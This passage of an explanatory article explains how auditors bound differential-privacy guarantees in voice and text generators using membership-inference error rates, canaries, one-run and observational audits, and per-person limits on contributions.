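The extra term δ allows for rare failures, and developers usually set it below one divided by the number of units. In the most common training method, the developer limits how far each example can move the model's parameters at each step, then adds random noise to hide the remaining influence. Ponomareva and colleagues call ε up to 1 strong protection and ε up to 10 reasonable, and say that an ε above 10 guarantees almost nothing on its own.

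An auditor can use the same inequality in the other direction. Let D be the training data with the podcaster's recordings, D′ the same data without them, and S all the results that lead an attack to conclude that she took part. The probability on the left is then the attack's true positive rate, and the one on the right is its false positive rate:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

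Cai and colleagues found 85.3% of speakers at a false positive rate of 1%. With a negligible δ, this gives a lower bound on ε of ln(0.853/0.01), or about 4.4. If the result is taken at face value, their ordinary fine-tuning could not have satisfied any person-level guarantee with an ε below 4.4.

The calculation ignores sampling error, which is large with so few speakers. Suppose an attack identified 21 of 25 members and wrongly flagged none of 25 non-members. The observed false positive rate is zero, which would make the bound on ε infinite. Auditors therefore replace the observed rates with cautious confidence limits, usually from Clopper-Pearson intervals, as *UniAud* (2025) describes. Here the true positive rate could be as low as 67% and the false positive rate as high as 11%, so the bound falls to about 1.8.

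The number of controls also limits what an audit can show. With 1,000 controls and no false accusations, the false positive rate could still be 0.3%. Even an attack that found every contributor would therefore give a lower bound on ε of only about ln(1/0.003), or 5.8. If the company falsely claimed ε = 8, an audit of this size could not expose it.

An audit always gives a lower bound on ε, because a better attack might find more leakage. A low bound after serious attempts is mildly reassuring, while a bound above the promised ε proves that the promise is wrong. Such errors are easy to make. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, many programs shuffle the training data and work through it in order, but calculate ε as if they had drawn each example at random. The true ε can then be up to four times the promised one.

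### One person with 400 recordings

Because the factors multiply across recordings, a guarantee of ε = 4 for each of a VCTK speaker's 400 recordings is only a guarantee of ε = 1,600 for the speaker. Guaranteeing ε = 4 for the speaker would require ε = 0.01 for each recording, and that much noise would probably drown out what the model was meant to learn.

The developer can instead cap the number of recordings per person. With a cap of ten, each recording needs ε = 0.4, but the developer discards 390 of every 400 recordings. Ponomareva and colleagues mention the median number of examples per person as a reasonable cap. More careful calculations for the usual training method considerably reduce the penalty for having several recordings per person.

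A third option is to limit each person's combined influence at every training step. This often gives better models for the same computation, but the developer must track who is speaking throughout training, and no well-known software library for private training supports it yet.

All three options work better with more people, because the noise has to hide one person whether the dataset contains a thousand or a million. Ponomareva and colleagues say that private fine-tuning of large language models typically needs at least tens of thousands of units. If voice models are similar, 1,000 speakers are too few for good quality. The company's 300,000 recordings would be much easier to protect if they came from 30,000 people reading ten sentences each, but that would cost more to organize and give the model less material on each voice.

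Podcasts raise a further problem because an interview contains two voices. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna et al., 2025) defines person-level privacy for examples that belong to several people, and proposes a simple procedure for selecting examples so that no person appears in more than a fixed number of them. An interview would count toward both speakers' limits. Even then, the guarantee weakens for a fact that several people mention, such as a relative's illness.

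### How researchers audited in 2025 and 2026

The standard way to measure an attack's error rates is to train the model many times with and without a given person's data. This can take hundreds or thousands of runs, according to *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025), so this method is infeasible for a large model.

In 2023 Thomas Steinke and colleagues showed that one training run can be enough if the auditor randomizes the inclusion of many examples at once. In the invented audit, the coin gave each linked person even odds of being in the training data. Under a person-level guarantee, the model's outputs can raise those odds to at most e^ε to 1. Of the 50 linked people, 40 were contributors, so the odds were 4 to 1 and the estimate of ε is ln 4, or about 1.4. With the test that Amin and colleagues derive, the 95% confidence lower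 bound on ε is about 0.8. A company that had promised ε = 0.5 per person would have to look for a bug. A company that had promised ε = 4 would pass, even with about 30 people exposed, because ε = 4 permits much more exposure.

Later work has tightened these audits. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) reports bounds from a single run that come close to the true ε in several settings. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing* used stronger attacks on image classifiers to raise the bounds by up to three times. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) audits the privacy of whole users in private evolution, a method that uses private data only to vote on which generated examples to keep. Practical attacks there fell well short of what the theory allows, and a tight audit still needed several runs, which is expensive for a system in production.

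Many auditors plant canaries in the training data, as the podcaster could with her nonsense sentences. For a person-level test, Ponomareva and colleagues advise inserting each canary at least as many times as the largest contributor appears. Mitchell and colleagues had a language model write unusual but readable emails, then trained a model on 3,000 of them along with real emails and kept another 3,000 as controls. They recommend planting canaries in the run that produces the final model, so that the audit covers the model people will use. Canaries also let auditors look at the test data without reading anybody's messages.

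Amin and colleagues use only the released data and a random control group, without canaries or access to the model. The table gives the number of unique personal details that reappeared in the synthetic text.

| Synthetic text | From the training half | From the control half |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, ordinary fine-tuning | 492 | 271 |
| Finance, private fine-tuning with ε = 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Finance, rewritten by a language model | 17 | 14 |
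| Postings, rewritten by a language model | 116 | 5 |

The rewriting model had instructions to leave out personal details. It seems to have done so for Finance, where the two counts are similar, but not for another collection, Postings. With private fine-tuning, the excess over the controls was too small to distinguish from chance. Ordinary fine-tuning produced far more matches of both kinds, so the private model also wrote fewer real-looking details in general. This may make it less useful for producing realistic data.

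Few developers publish such tests. In a review that Plasencia Palacios and colleagues cite, 78 of 92 papers on synthetic data included privacy as a use, but only 39 measured it. Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025) come close to a person-level audit of a real release in *Aim High, Stay Private*. Their university had collected survey answers and sleep measurements from about 600 students. The team first re-identified participants in its own data by matching sleep times and stress scores that appeared in two tables without names. It then made a differentially private synthetic version, tested whether an attacker could tell that a given student had taken part, and published the data. With ε = 5, the data remained useful for research.

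No developer seems to have published anything comparable for voices. Cai and colleagues, who work at universities, write that nobody had previously built a membership test for modern text-to-speech models that needs only the models' outputs. They fine-tuned public models, so their results don't describe any product on sale. The Google studies also used public datasets instead of customers' data. Stanton and colleagues compared the voices from their own generator with those of its training speakers, but only by medians.

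### Who could run an audit

Only the developer can carry out every step, because the coin flips have to come before training. But the developer also has an interest in a good result, and a careless attack can make any system look safe, so an independent laboratory could run the attack instead. The developer would give the laboratory the outputs, the recordings of all 2,000 people without their group assignments, and the ability to generate more speech. The laboratory would submit its list of links before learning the coin flips. To avoid holding 2,000 people's voices itself, it might do better to run the attack on the developer's computers. The recruits would have to agree to this use of their recordings when they sign up.

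Most generators already in use were trained without randomly choosing which examples to include. Cebere and colleagues describe an "accountability gap" in which outsiders can't randomize the training data of the large models that carry the greatest risks, so they have to rely on the developer's cooperation. They propose treating the audit as an observational study. The auditor collects examples known to be in the training data and others known not to be. A separate program then estimates how easily the two groups can be told apart without the model. The auditor corrects the audit's result for this and attributes only the remainder to the model.

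The first group could be fifty former contributors who have invoices from the voice company, and the second could be fifty similar voice actors who never worked for it. Everyone in both groups would need recordings of similar quality, and the company's service would have to accept reference clips. Cebere and colleagues got useful bounds for an image classifier and a small language model, but the method loses power when the two groups differ too much. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) is also meant for third-party audits, but it covers only the labels attached to training examples, and its guarantees depend on assumptions about the data.

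A data protection authority may be best placed to close the gap because it can ask a developer for the contributor list and training records, which no outside attack can replace. For future models, it could also ask whether the developer set aside a random control group before training, which takes little effort at that stage and can't be done afterwards.
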